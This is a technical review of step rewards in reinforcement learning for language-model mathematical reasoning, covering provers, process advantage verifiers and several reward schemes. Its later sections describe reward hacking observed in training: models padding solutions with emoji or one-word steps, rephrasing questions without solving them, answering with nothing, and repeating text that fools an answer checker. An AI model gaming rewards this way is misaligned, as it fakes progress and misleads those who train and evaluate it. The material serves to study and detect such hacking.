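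Step rewards can change the goal if they come from a learned predictor that also scores the finished solution. Suppose the predictor gives 0.90 to a confident wrong answer and 0.30 to a clumsy correct one. With α = 3, and leaving out the constant for the starting point, the wrong answer gets 0 + 2.70 = 2.70 and the correct one gets 1 + 0.90 = 1.90. The intermediate predictions cancel, but the model still learns to give the wrong answer because its total reward is higher.

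Solutions that reach the length limit cause the same kind of error. If the estimated success rate starts at 0.40 and is 0.60 when the model reaches the limit without an answer, the differences add up to 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20, which rewards a failure. The program has to add a final difference of −0.60, which brings the total to −0.40, the same as for any other failure.

A non-zero end value can also be deliberate. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) build step rewards for training without an answer key. Their reward model estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes the correct answer unreachable, given that no earlier step did. The product of 1 − h over all steps so far is S(t), the probability that the correct answer is still reachable after step t. They use log S(t) as the potential, so the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). A restatement that certainly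 does no harm gets zero, the maximum for any step, so padding cannot raise the total.

Over a solution of T steps, these rewards add up to log S(T), the logarithm of the reward model's estimate that the answer is correct. Without a checked outcome alongside them, this estimate becomes the goal, and the shaping theorem doesn't protect against errors in it. The logarithm also changes the goal, even when the estimates are accurate. A strategy that ends with an estimate of 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half succeeds in 50% of attempts, while one that always ends with 0.40 succeeds in 40%. Their average totals are −2.31 and −0.92, so maximising the average total favours the strategy that succeeds less often.

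## Choosing the model whose success rate is measured

Jia and colleagues proved that the step differences of any policy can serve as rewards without changing which policy is best. That leaves open which policy to measure, and many policies are useless for the purpose because their success rate hardly moves, whatever the step. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. A weak model sometimes eliminates y, which is right, and sometimes writes 10x + 9y = 25, which is wrong, and it rarely reaches the answer from either line. A very strong model reaches the answer from both lines, because it notices the mistake or starts again with its own method. A model in between succeeds after the good line and fails after the bad one. The table puts illustrative numbers on the three cases:

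| Measured model | Rate before | Rate after good line | Rate after bad line | Step differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | +0.01 and −0.01 |
| In between | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.40 and −0.40 |
| Very strong | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | +0.01 and −0.01 |

A weak model in training therefore gets little guidance from its own step differences, and no more from those of a near-perfect model.

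### Adding a prover's differences to the base policy's success rate

Setlur and colleagues presented their process advantage verifiers at ICLR 2025. Both search and training use the verifiers' predictions in the effective reward, Q^π + αA^μ, for a base policy π and a prover μ. The first term ties the reward to getting right answers. With only A^μ, the difference in the prover's success rate, training would resemble imitation learning, in which a model learns to match another model or slightly improve on it. Setlur and colleagues want the base policy to become much better than the prover, which may be the weaker of the two.

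If the prover is the base policy itself, the average training update has the same direction as with the outcome reward alone. A single update can still be less noisy, which is the aim of Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO. In a beam search, adding the base policy's own differences in success rate changes which prefixes are kept, as in the earlier example of a beam that holds two prefixes.

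The guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't cover the effective reward, because each difference counts only for its own step. An appendix to the conference version nevertheless describes the reward as a case of such shaping.

### When a prover's differences help

To find out which provers improve a base policy, Setlur and colleagues analyse the idealised update from earlier, which multiplies the probability of each possible step by exp(γ × effective reward) and rescales. For a small learning rate γ, the new probability of step a at a given prefix is roughly:

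π_new(a) ≈ π(a) × [1 + γ(A^π(a) + αA^μ(a) − αm)]

Here, m is the prover's average difference over the base policy's steps at that prefix. The base policy's own differences average zero, so they don't need this correction.

The base policy gains if it now writes steps with a positive A^π more often. Averaging A^π over the new probabilities gives the gain from the choice at this prefix:

gain ≈ γ × [variance of A^π + α × average of (A^π A^μ)]

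By the performance difference lemma, the gain for whole solutions is the sum of these terms over the prefixes the updated model visits. The variance comes from the outcome reward and is never negative. The average product measures *agreement*. It is positive if the prover's success rate tends to rise after the same steps as the base policy's, and negative if the two tend to move in opposite directions.

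The published result, theorem 3.1, has a different form. For α = 1 and some positive constant β, it states:

gain ≥ βγ × [variance of A^μ + average of (A^μ A^π)]

Both terms are averages over prefixes. Setlur and colleagues conclude that a good prover is *complementary* to the base policy, which means that the prover's success rate varies a lot between the base policy's steps but doesn't rank them too differently from the base policy's own success rate. The minus sign before the agreement term in the last lines of their appendix is a misprint. The preceding line and the theorem in the main text both have a plus, and a minus would mean that disagreement helps.

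Another, more serious sign error is in a line of the proof that adds the update's effect on the average of A^μ, when the preceding lines show that it should be subtracted. With the sign corrected, the lower bound is usually negative, so it guarantees nothing.

A simple case shows that the theorem can't hold as stated. Suppose the base policy almost always fails after either of two steps, while the prover always succeeds after one and always fails after the other. If the base policy writes each step half the time, the variance of the prover's differences is 0.25, and the theorem implies a proportional gain. But after one small update, the base policy writes the better step only slightly more often and still almost always fails after it.

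The next table returns to the earlier choice between steps X and Y. The base policy writes each step half the time, and its success rate is 0.60 after X and 0.50 after Y. The last column uses the direct calculation with α = 3 and counts only the effect of this choice.

| Prover | Rate after X | Rate after Y | Variance of A^μ | Agreement | Gain divided by γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the same step | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.040 | +0.010 | +0.0325 |
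| Sees no difference | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | +0.0025 |
| Prefers the other step | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.010 | −0.005 | −0.0125 |

For the prover that prefers the other step, the sum of variance and agreement is still positive, even though the update makes the base policy worse. The variance of A^μ indicates how far the prover can shift the base policy. The calculation covers only one update, so it leaves out any later gain from the base policy learning to continue as the prover does.

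A weak prover can still help a strong base policy, because their agreement on which steps are better doesn't depend on the prover's average success rate. Suppose the base policy succeeds at a rate of 0.95 after one step and 0.90 after another, while the prover succeeds at 0.50 and 0.10. Both succeed more often after the first step, but the difference is eight times as large for the prover.

### Best-of-K provers

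One way to get a prover of adjustable strength is to give the base policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If the base policy succeeds at rate p, this prover succeeds at rate 1 − (1 − p)^K, as in the formula for hard labels, provided that whoever picks among the attempts always recognises a right answer. The table shows how the size of a step difference changes with K:

| Change in the base policy's rate | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 32 | K = 100 |
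|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.006 |
| From 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 0.0007 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

For the harder prefix, the difference peaks at about 0.40 near K = 10 and then shrinks, because a model with enough attempts succeeds either way. For the easier prefix, any K above 1 reduces the difference. In general, best-of-K multiplies a small change in a success rate p by about K(1 − p)^(K−1). This factor exceeds 1 only where the base policy succeeds less than 37% of the time for K = 4, and less than 11% of the time for K = 32.

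The six-step example starts at a success rate of 0.40, so best-of-4 is already rather strong for it:

| Step k | What the step does | Base policy's difference | Best-of-4 difference | Best-of-32 difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets up the right equation | +0.20 | +0.10 | almost 0 |
| 2 | Restates the problem | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Makes an arithmetic slip | −0.40 | −0.38 | −0.001 |
| 4 | Finds and fixes the slip | +0.45 | +0.39 | +0.001 |
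| 5 | Completes the calculation | +0.30 | +0.02 | almost 0 |
| 6 | States the answer | +0.05 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Best-of-4 still picks out the slip and its repair, but it gives the calculation in step 5 hardly more credit than the restatement.

Setlur and colleagues obtain these rates by applying the formula to a predictor of the base policy's success rate, without running rollouts from a separate prover. The best-of-K prover's rates therefore add no information to the predictor's output. If the rates are those of the current base policy, the best-of-K prover always ranks steps from the same prefix in the same order as the base policy, so agreement is never negative and the reversal between X and Y cannot happen.

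Training with such a prover concentrates on prefixes where the base policy usually fails. When the base policy's success rate is low, the prover's differences in success rate are about K times the base policy's, so the update is about 1 + αK times as large as with the outcome reward alone. When the base policy's success rate is high, the prover adds almost nothing to the update.

Setlur and colleagues derive a stronger claim from theorem 3.1, that the variance term grows with K² at low success rates while misalignment grows at most with K. Calculated directly, the gain grows only linearly with K.

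Errors in the predicted success rate grow along with the signal. If the predictor estimates a prefix's success rate as 0.10 when the true rate is 0.05, the calculated best-of-4 rate is 0.34 instead of 0.19.

### A hidden sequence of five tokens

Setlur and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial task in which they could measure success rates almost exactly. A small network writes 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 15 and earns a reward of 1 only if a hidden sequence of five tokens appears among them. Whenever the latest tokens match the beginning of the hidden sequence, the prover gives the correct next token a weight w and the other 14 tokens equal weights. If each of those equal weights is 1, the prover writes the correct next token 42% of the time when w = 10 and 88% of the time when w = 100.

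The network started by imitating a policy with w = 5. With a prover of w = 10 and α = 1, it reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 1,000 updates, while training on the outcome reward alone took more than 10,000. After 100 updates, the chance of finding the sequence at least once in N attempts grew five times as fast with N as it did under the outcome reward.

Only provers with w between 8 and 15 helped. Weaker provers couldn't finish the sequence even when the network had written part of it correctly, while stronger ones finished it from almost any prefix. In both cases, most differences in success rate were close to zero.

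The task favours the method in one respect. The prover's rule contains the hidden sequence, so differences in the prover's success rate give the network part of the answer, when it would otherwise learn only whether it succeeded. A prover for mathematics problems isn't given the answer and has to solve the problem itself.

### Beam search on competition mathematics

The 2024 search experiments use Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on MATH. The beam search holds up to 128 prefixes, samples three next steps for each, and keeps those with the highest effective reward. An outcome reward model, which scores finished solutions, then selects the final answer. The prover is best-of-4, with α = 0.5 for the two smaller models and 0.2 for the largest. For comparison, Setlur and colleagues sampled up to 128 complete solutions and used the outcome reward model to select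 one.

| Base policy | Gain in accuracy over reranking | Compute saving in the figure | Compute saving in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 10 points | 5 times | 10 times |
| Gemma 9B | 10 points | 2 times | 10 times |
| Gemma 27B | 8 points | 1.5 times | 5 times |

The paper gives two sets of savings without explaining why, and its abstract uses the lower one. The savings are for matching the accuracy of reranking 128 solutions. They don't account for the verifier, whose training data is about ten times as large as an outcome reward model's.

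This comparison changes both the scoring and the search procedure. Setlur and colleagues separated the two for the 9B model. Beam search with the effective reward needed an eighth of the compute of beam search with absolute scores. When they used the process advantage verifier only to rerank finished solutions by their lowest step score, it beat the outcome reward model by 4 points at 128 solutions. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the scores while the solutions were incomplete.

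They also measured how well the scores at each step predict the final outcome. The effective reward made fewer errors than the predicted absolute score at every step, especially early on. This could not happen if the success rates were exact, because the base policy's own rate is the probability that its solution will succeed. Part of the effective reward's advantage in search may therefore come from compensating for errors in the absolute scores, and a better predictor might reduce that advantage.

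To test how the prover's strength affects accuracy, Setlur and colleagues used the 2B model with best-of-K as the prover, for K = 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Best-of-4 gave the highest accuracy at every beam width. This supports using a prover of intermediate strength, but they chose α using the base policy as its own prover and then kept it fixed. K also changes the size of the differences in success rate, so the test varied both the prover's strength and its influence on the score. A larger α might have suited best-of-32 better.

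Setlur and colleagues then swapped provers among the three models, using a beam of 16. The 2B model did best with the 9B prover, and the 9B model did best with the 27B prover. The 27B model also did best with the 9B prover, although it is a weaker model. They presume that the 9B model distinguishes better between the larger model's steps. The 2024 version of the paper describes these provers as the fine-tuned models, while the conference version describes them as best-of-4 versions of those models.

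The conference version adds a comparison with AlphaLLM, a search method that favours prefixes from which sampled steps change the success rate a lot. Process advantage verifiers needed an eighth as much compute as AlphaLLM. AlphaLLM gives as large a bonus for a step that ruins a solution as for one that rescues it, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Reinforcement learning with a weaker prover

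For training, Setlur and colleagues started from 2B and 9B models that they had further fine-tuned on each model's own correct solutions. The best prover for both was the fine-tuned 2B model without this further step, given a single attempt. It was weaker than the 9B model from the start, and within a few updates it was also weaker than the 2B model being trained. They kept the prover's verifier fixed throughout training, and the verifier continued to help.

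| | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight α | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Accuracy on 500 MATH problems, three runs | 25.7% to 25.9% | 55.6% to 55.9% |
| Gain over the starting model | 11 points | 15 points |
| Gain over training on outcomes only | 7 points | 6 or 7 points |
| Reduction in updates to match outcome-only training | 6 times | 5 times |

For the 9B model, the main text reports a gain of more than 7 points over outcome-only training, while the appendix reports 6. The results don't depend on a precise α, since most values from 0.5 to 6.0 beat outcome-only training.

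The verifier scored each prefix separately, about ten per solution, so scoring took ten times as much computation. Even so, the 2B model reached the accuracy of outcome-only training with about 2.5 × 10^18 arithmetic operations instead of 5.9 × 10^18. Those figures cover the reinforcement learning but not the rollouts used to train the verifier.

Training with the prover also kept the model's solutions more varied. Given up to 128 attempts per problem, the 2B model trained this way was over 7 percentage points more likely to find a right answer at least once than the model trained only on outcomes. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-only model was less likely to do so than the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues explain that the outcome reward lowers the probability of every step in a failed solution, while the effective reward can still reinforce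 a step that raised the prover's success rate. Using beam search with 16 or 32 candidates, the prover-trained model solved many problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

These experiments leave some doubt about how much the choice of prover contributed. The 2B model's prover was an earlier version of the model itself, so at first the differences in the prover's success rate must have resembled the base policy's own. In that case, the average update points in nearly the same direction as with the outcome reward, and the speed-up would come mostly from lower noise. The noise is lower because a predicted difference doesn't depend on how one solution ended. The clearest evidence that the prover matters is a run in which the 9B model improved much more with the 2B prover than with the fine-tuned 9B model as prover.

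Setlur and colleagues also tried to make a strong prover useful by discounting its success for each additional step it needs. With a discount of 0.9 per step, if a prover needs five more steps before a useful line and four after it, its discounted success would rise from 0.59 to 0.66, while a restatement would leave it at 0.59. Training the 2B model with a discounted 9B prover still worked less well than training it with an undiscounted 2B prover. They found that the strong prover tends to ignore the partial solution and write its own from the beginning, so it needs about the same number of steps from any prefix.

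### Idle steps under strong and weak provers

A restatement normally has a difference of zero under any prover, but how that zero affects training depends on the other steps' differences. By the performance difference lemma, the prover's differences over a solution written by the base policy sum on average to the base policy's success rate minus the prover's.

Suppose the base policy takes ten steps per attempt and solves a problem 40% of the time, while the prover solves it 90% of the time. The ten differences then add up to −0.50 on average, or −0.05 per step, so a restatement, whose difference is zero, scores above average. With α = 3 and the average effective reward as the baseline, the restatement gets a credit of about +0.15 at a typical prefix. If the prover solves the problem 20% of the time, the average difference per step is +0.02 and the restatement gets about −0.06.

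So a prover stronger than the base policy tends to encourage idle steps, and a weaker one tends to discourage them. This may be another reason the 2B prover worked best in training. The effect holds only on average, and a step that clearly raises both models' success rates still earns more than a restatement under either prover.

Best-of-K provers have the same bias, since they are always at least as strong as the base policy. If the base policy's success rate is 0.50 from a prefix, and two equally likely next steps change it to 0.30 and 0.70, the best-of-4 differences are −0.18 and +0.05. These average −0.06, while a step that only restates earlier work scores zero.

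### Keeping the prover suited to the model

The right prover changes as the base policy improves, and Setlur and colleagues found no automatic way to choose one. They suggest training the prover and the base policy together, as in a two-player game, but leave this as an open question. For now, one has to try several provers and values of α on held-out problems.

The verifier also becomes less reliable as training continues, because it learned from prefixes that earlier models wrote. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) reports this problem on a generalised version of the hidden-sequence task, where a trained verifier had poor accuracy on solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning. Fresh rollouts from the prover would avoid prediction errors but require more compute.

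In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) used such rollouts in their own implementation of the method. The model's task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. On small graphs, where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct starts with a success rate of about 20%, both the method and outcome-only training worked. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never found the path. Using a best-of-4 version of the same model as the prover did not help, because its success rate was also zero.

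Their next provers were best-of-4 versions of two trained models that solved 65% and 85% of the large graphs. These provers gave non-zero differences in success rate for about 50% and 60% of steps, but the model in training still never solved a large graph. Its answers often turned into repeated characters or words that filled the available space. Prakash and Buvanesh believe that the provers were poorly aligned with the model in training.

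The provers may also have been too strong. If all the graphs were equally hard, four attempts would raise a success rate of 65% to 98.5% and one of 85% to 99.9%. When the base policy always fails, the differences in such a prover's success rate add up to nearly −1 per solution, so text that leaves the success rate unchanged scores better than the average real attempt. The failure also fits the direct calculation of the gain, in which a base policy that fails after every step gains nothing from one small update, however much the prover's success rate varies.

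When Prakash and Buvanesh added graphs with five branches of five nodes to the training problems, the model learned to solve the large graphs from the outcome reward alone. They tested a single small model on one artificial task, so the result is weak evidence about mathematics, but it shows that informative differences from a prover are not enough by themselves.

In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid the search for a separate prover by using the model itself, without further time to think. The model thinks at length before it answers, and they divide this thinking into *episodes*, passages that end where the model changes course with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". To measure progress, they stop the model after an episode, tell it that time is up and make it answer at once. The reward for an episode is the change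 in the success rate of these forced answers.

This prover is deliberately weaker than the base policy. A model that can continue for thousands of tokens can often recover from a wasted passage, so its ordinary success rate hardly changes. A forced answer, however, depends on what the model has worked out so far. The reinforcement learning version samples these answers from the model being trained, so the prover improves as that model does.

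Qu and colleagues first applied the measurement to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In solutions with 41 to 45 episodes, accuracy did not rise with each episode and sometimes fell, which suggests that much of the thinking was unproductive by this measure. They then trained two smaller models with the progress reward added to the outcome reward. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, in per cent:

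| Starting model | Before training | Outcome reward only | With progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | 47.1 |

The progress reward improves on outcome-only training by about one point, far less than the six or seven points that Setlur and colleagues report. Both starting models had already been through reinforcement learning or had learned from models that had, which left less room for improvement. The saving in tokens was larger, with outcome-only training using about 1.5 times as many. A plain length penalty, which Qu and colleagues tried on DeepScaleR, lowered average accuracy to 50.8%.

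## How models exploit step rewards, and how to test for it

The choice of prover matters little if a model can collect step rewards without getting closer to an answer. Doing so is a form of *reward hacking*, earning a high reward through behaviour that doesn't serve the reward's purpose. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the objective for step rewards as the expected sum of the step scores. A model can raise that sum by writing better steps or by writing more of them, and in several experiments models soon learned to write more.

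### A return of 146 from near-empty steps

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* reports training runs with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. The runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method whose baseline comes from a second network trained to predict returns. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step also earned a score of at most 1 point from a process reward model. The table gives percentage accuracy on the MATH test problems. "Greedy" means the model always chose its most likely next token, and "sampled" means it drew tokens at random from its own probabilities.

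| Reward in training | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Outcome only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Outcome + raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Outcome + normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Outcome + normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Outcome + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Outcome + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
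| Outcome + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Training with raw step scores for one pass through the problems cut the model's accuracy by more than half. In one sample from this run, the model was asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It began with short headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which contain no mathematics but scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Much later, its steps consisted of an emoji or a single word such as "ready" or "nothing". The sample's total return was 146.42, which requires more than 140 steps even if every step gets the maximum score.

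The reward model gave the emoji and the single words low scores, from 0.12 to 0.20. But the scores were summed, and each was above zero, so the model raised its total by writing more of these steps. A more accurate reward model would not have removed this incentive. With the hard labels used for training, a prefix with a success rate of only 0.02 still gets a positive label 15% of the time, so even a perfect predictor of those labels would give it a score of 0.15.

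Clip, which gives good steps zero reward and penalises poor ones, and Delta, which makes each score count only once, both prevented the collapse but otherwise added little to the outcome reward alone. Compared with that baseline, greedy accuracy changed by −0.28 points with Clip, +0.10 with Delta and +0.86 with both. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so the standard error of a single accuracy near 30% is about 0.65 points. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combination changed greedy accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 points. Sampled accuracy rose for all six, by 0.41 to 1.84 points, which is better evidence of a small real benefit.

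### Rephrasing the problem

Even without a growing sum, a model can learn to write useless steps. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a model with the absolute score of a strong prover, it learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. Such a prover gives a restatement an absolute score close to 1 but a step difference of zero.

An example shows why this matters in training. Suppose the prover's success rate is 0.95 before a step. A restatement leaves it at 0.95, while a real attempt raises it to 0.97, and the model currently writes each of them half the time. Whenever it samples one of the two, a policy-gradient update shifts its preference for the restatement by these amounts, before multiplying by the learning rate:

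| Weight on the sampled step | Shift after sampling the restatement | Shift after sampling the attempt | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | +0.475 | −0.485 | −0.005 |
| Step difference | 0 | −0.010 | −0.005 |

Both weights give the same average shift, but with the absolute score each update is almost 100 times as large as that average. It would take about 37,000 samples at this prefix for the average shift to be two standard errors from zero with the absolute score, compared with four with the step difference. Before then, chance can decide the outcome. If the model happens to sample the restatement more often at first, the restatement becomes more likely, so the model samples it even more often and rarely tries anything else.

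If the program evaluated both possible steps at every update, as in the idealised training that Setlur and colleagues analyse, this noise would disappear and the two scores would be equivalent. PPO's learned baseline should remove most of the noise. This may be why the Delta rule remained stable even though it also uses an absolute score as a weight.

### Crediting a solution with its worst step

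Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the summation itself. When researchers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they often rate each solution by its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues apply the same rule in training, in a method they call PURE. It replaces each step score r_i with

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

and then adds the new scores up as usual. The temperature T controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. As T approaches zero, every score except the lowest becomes zero. Each step up to the worst one then gets the worst score as its return, and each later step gets zero.

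PURE needs negative scores for bad steps. Cheng and colleagues trained their reward model on the human labels in PRM800K, and it gives wrong steps negative scores in the solution they analyse. Success rates are never negative. With the rates from the six-step example and T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues use, the arithmetic slip gets a higher return (0.20) than its repair (0.01). Subtracting 0.5 from every rate first gives more sensible returns for these two steps, −0.28 for the slip and about zero for the repair, but the two sound steps before the slip also get −0.28.

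PURE made training much more stable. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, summed step scores caused a collapse at update 25, even when the model also received rewards for correct answers. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. PURE remained stable for over 200 updates and needed only about 30% as many updates as outcome-only training to reach the same accuracy. The table gives the averages over the five tests:

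| Starting model | Before training | Outcome only | PURE, step scores only | PURE + answers to a tenth of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

These figures are for the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show what happened after it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combined reward's five-point lead over outcome-only training comes almost entirely from AMC23, a test of 40 problems, where accuracy was 82.5% with the combined reward and 60.0% with outcome-only training. On the other four tests, the combined reward averaged 46.0% and outcome-only training averaged 45.3%.

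### Planning without solving, single steps and empty answers

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking that they saw in training:

- **Thinking without solving.** Asked for the value of a trigonometric sum, a model wrote seven titled steps about which identities to use and never carried out the calculation. General remarks are hard to get wrong and earn high scores, whereas calculations risk errors. Summing the scores widens this gap.
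- **Writing everything as one step.** This happened when the program subtracted the average step reward from every step, which put solutions with many steps at a disadvantage. The program split solutions at blank lines, so the model stopped writing blank lines. In one example, it placed a triangle wrongly in the coordinate plane and gave the length of a median as √545 instead of 30, all in a single step. Cheng and colleagues solved this by spreading the baseline over tokens, using the maximum answer length for every solution.
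- **Answering with nothing.** Some models replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the answer empty. The reward model reads from left to right, so when it scores a harmless opening it can't know that nothing will follow. With step scores alone, all of the PURE runs eventually ended this way. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run it began at update 270, when the step reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Including checked answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented it.

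Training can collapse even when a checker verifies the final answers. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B and doubled step rewards, wrong answers had long been more repetitive than correct ones, without causing harm. At update 361, the checker first accepted long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and accuracy collapsed four updates later. Cheng and colleagues then gave such answers no outcome reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition measure didn't detect.

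### Step rewards that multiply to the chance of success

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without an answer key, using several reward models. With an ordinary process reward model, and with one that learns to rank steps (PQM), the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The answers grew longer and became almost entirely repetition. Asked for the sum of the first nine terms of an arithmetic sequence, one model correctly derived that the fifth term was 9, which makes the sum 81, but wrote "9 · 99". It then repeated "Sum of the first 9 terms" and ended with line after line of "Let9".

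Conditional Reward Modeling does not reward a model for repeating a harmless restatement, because its step reward, log(1 − h), is never positive. Here h is the estimated chance that the step ruins a solution that was still sound.

The conditional definition is essential, because taking logarithms of ordinary scores creates the opposite problem. At a success rate of 0.60, each restatement would add log 0.60 = −0.51 to the total reward, and ten would add −5.1. The total would count the same doubt about the solution at every step, so the model would earn the most reward by writing as little as possible. When Zhang and colleagues took logarithms of the two other models' scores, the answers got shorter. They also got shorter when the reward was 1 − h without the logarithm, although one would expect a sum of positive rewards to favour longer answers.

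The table gives averages over the six mathematics tests of Zhang and colleagues, in per cent:

| Reward in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 36.9 |
| PQM | 36.6 |
| Logarithm of the ordinary scores | 35.3 |
| 1 − h without the logarithm | 36.8 |
| PURE, step scores only | 42.2 |
| Outcome only | 43.7 |
| Conditional rewards | 48.5 |
| Conditional rewards + outcome | 49.7 |

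Conditional rewards, which don't use any answers, did better than the outcome reward. The size of the lead is uncertain because two of the tests are very small. The model solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 after training with conditional rewards alone, and 10 after training with the outcome reward as well.

A drawback of this definition is that the estimated chance that the solution is still correct can never rise from one step to the next, so correcting a mistake doesn't recover the reward lost by making it. Also, because the highest possible total reward is zero, an answer that ends after one harmless line could score well if the reward model doesn't recognise that it is finished.

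### When a longer wrong answer pays

The next method rewards sound reasoning even in a failed solution, which raises the question of whether a model can profit by stretching that part out. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, have a teacher model mark the first mistake in each wrong answer and give the tokens before it more credit than those after it. With A for the credit that GRPO gives to correct answers, the credit per token is:

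- A − b in a correct answer
- λA − b before the first mistake in a wrong answer
- GRPO's negative credit, also minus b, from the mistake onward

The number λ sets how much the sound part of a wrong answer earns, and b makes all credits average zero over the group's tokens. Han and colleagues give two conditions that together rule out gains from added length:

1. A correct answer always gets more total credit than a wrong one. It is enough that λ is below the average length of correct answers divided by the maximum length. That ratio was about 0.3 in their training.
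2. A wrong answer can't raise its total by lengthening the part before the mistake. This requires λA − b ≤ 0. With b around 0.05, λ has to be close to zero.

Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, so that A = 1, and b = 0.05. A correct answer of 1,229 tokens earns total credit of 1,168. With λ = 0.5, a wrong answer whose first mistake comes after 4,000 tokens earns 1,800 before that mistake, which breaks the first condition. With λ = 0.2, it earns 600, which satisfies the first condition but still breaks the second, because every extra token adds 0.15.

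Han and colleagues chose λ = 0. In their tests, raising λ to 1 lengthened the average answer from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens and lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 64.0%. Answers did not get longer at λ = 0.5, which is above the limit of 0.3, so violating the first condition doesn't always lead to hacking. They also consider the second condition stricter than necessary, since the added tokens may be useful reasoning. They instruct their teacher to count repetition as a mistake but to overlook slips that the model later corrects.

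Setting λ = 0 meets the second condition only when b is not negative, which is the case Han and colleagues analyse. But b can be negative. Suppose there are six correct answers of 1,000 tokens and six wrong ones of 2,500 tokens, and each wrong answer makes its first mistake halfway through. Then b = −0.07, and every token before a mistake receives +0.07, so padding would increase the model's reward unless the teacher flagged it. As a separate safeguard, Han and colleagues treat answers that reach the length limit as wrong from the first token. Otherwise a model could get credit for reasoning that contains no mistake only because it never finishes.

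### Tests to run before training

Most of these failures can be detected without training anything. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* demonstrates three tests on a problem about dividing 220 baseball cards. Each test pads a finished solution and compares its return with the original's. A fourth test, with a slip and its repair, covers a weakness that padding can miss. Starting from a set of correct solutions, make four altered copies of each:

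1. Add nonsense steps such as "Step done." at the end.
2. Repeat a step from the middle.
3. Repeat the final line, "The answer is: 110."
4. Insert an arithmetic slip followed by its repair.

The next step is to compute the returns with the program that will compute them in training. All the copies are still correct, so none should get a higher return than the original. It helps to try 1, 10 and 100 repetitions, because some schemes fail only when there are many.

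The next table applies the tests to the six-step example. Each padding test adds ten steps, and the slip-and-repair test adds one slip and its repair. Nonsense steps score 0.15, as in the sample with the return of 146. In the two rows based on differences, the checked outcome replaces the last step's score. The table omits the separate outcome reward because it is the same for every copy. Bold marks a failure.

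| Scheme | Original | Nonsense at the end | Repeated middle step | Repeated ending | Slip and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute scores | 4.00 | **5.50** | **10.00** | **14.00** | **4.85** |
| Sum with a penalty of 0.1 per step | 3.40 | **3.90** | **8.40** | **12.40** | **4.05** |
| Mean score (length normalisation) | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.63 | **0.88** | 0.61 |
| Clip, threshold 0.5 | −0.30 | −3.80 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
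| Delta | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Step differences | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Positive differences only | 1.00 | **1.85** | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.45** |
| PURE, T = 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.15 | **0.28** | 0.22 | 0.21 |

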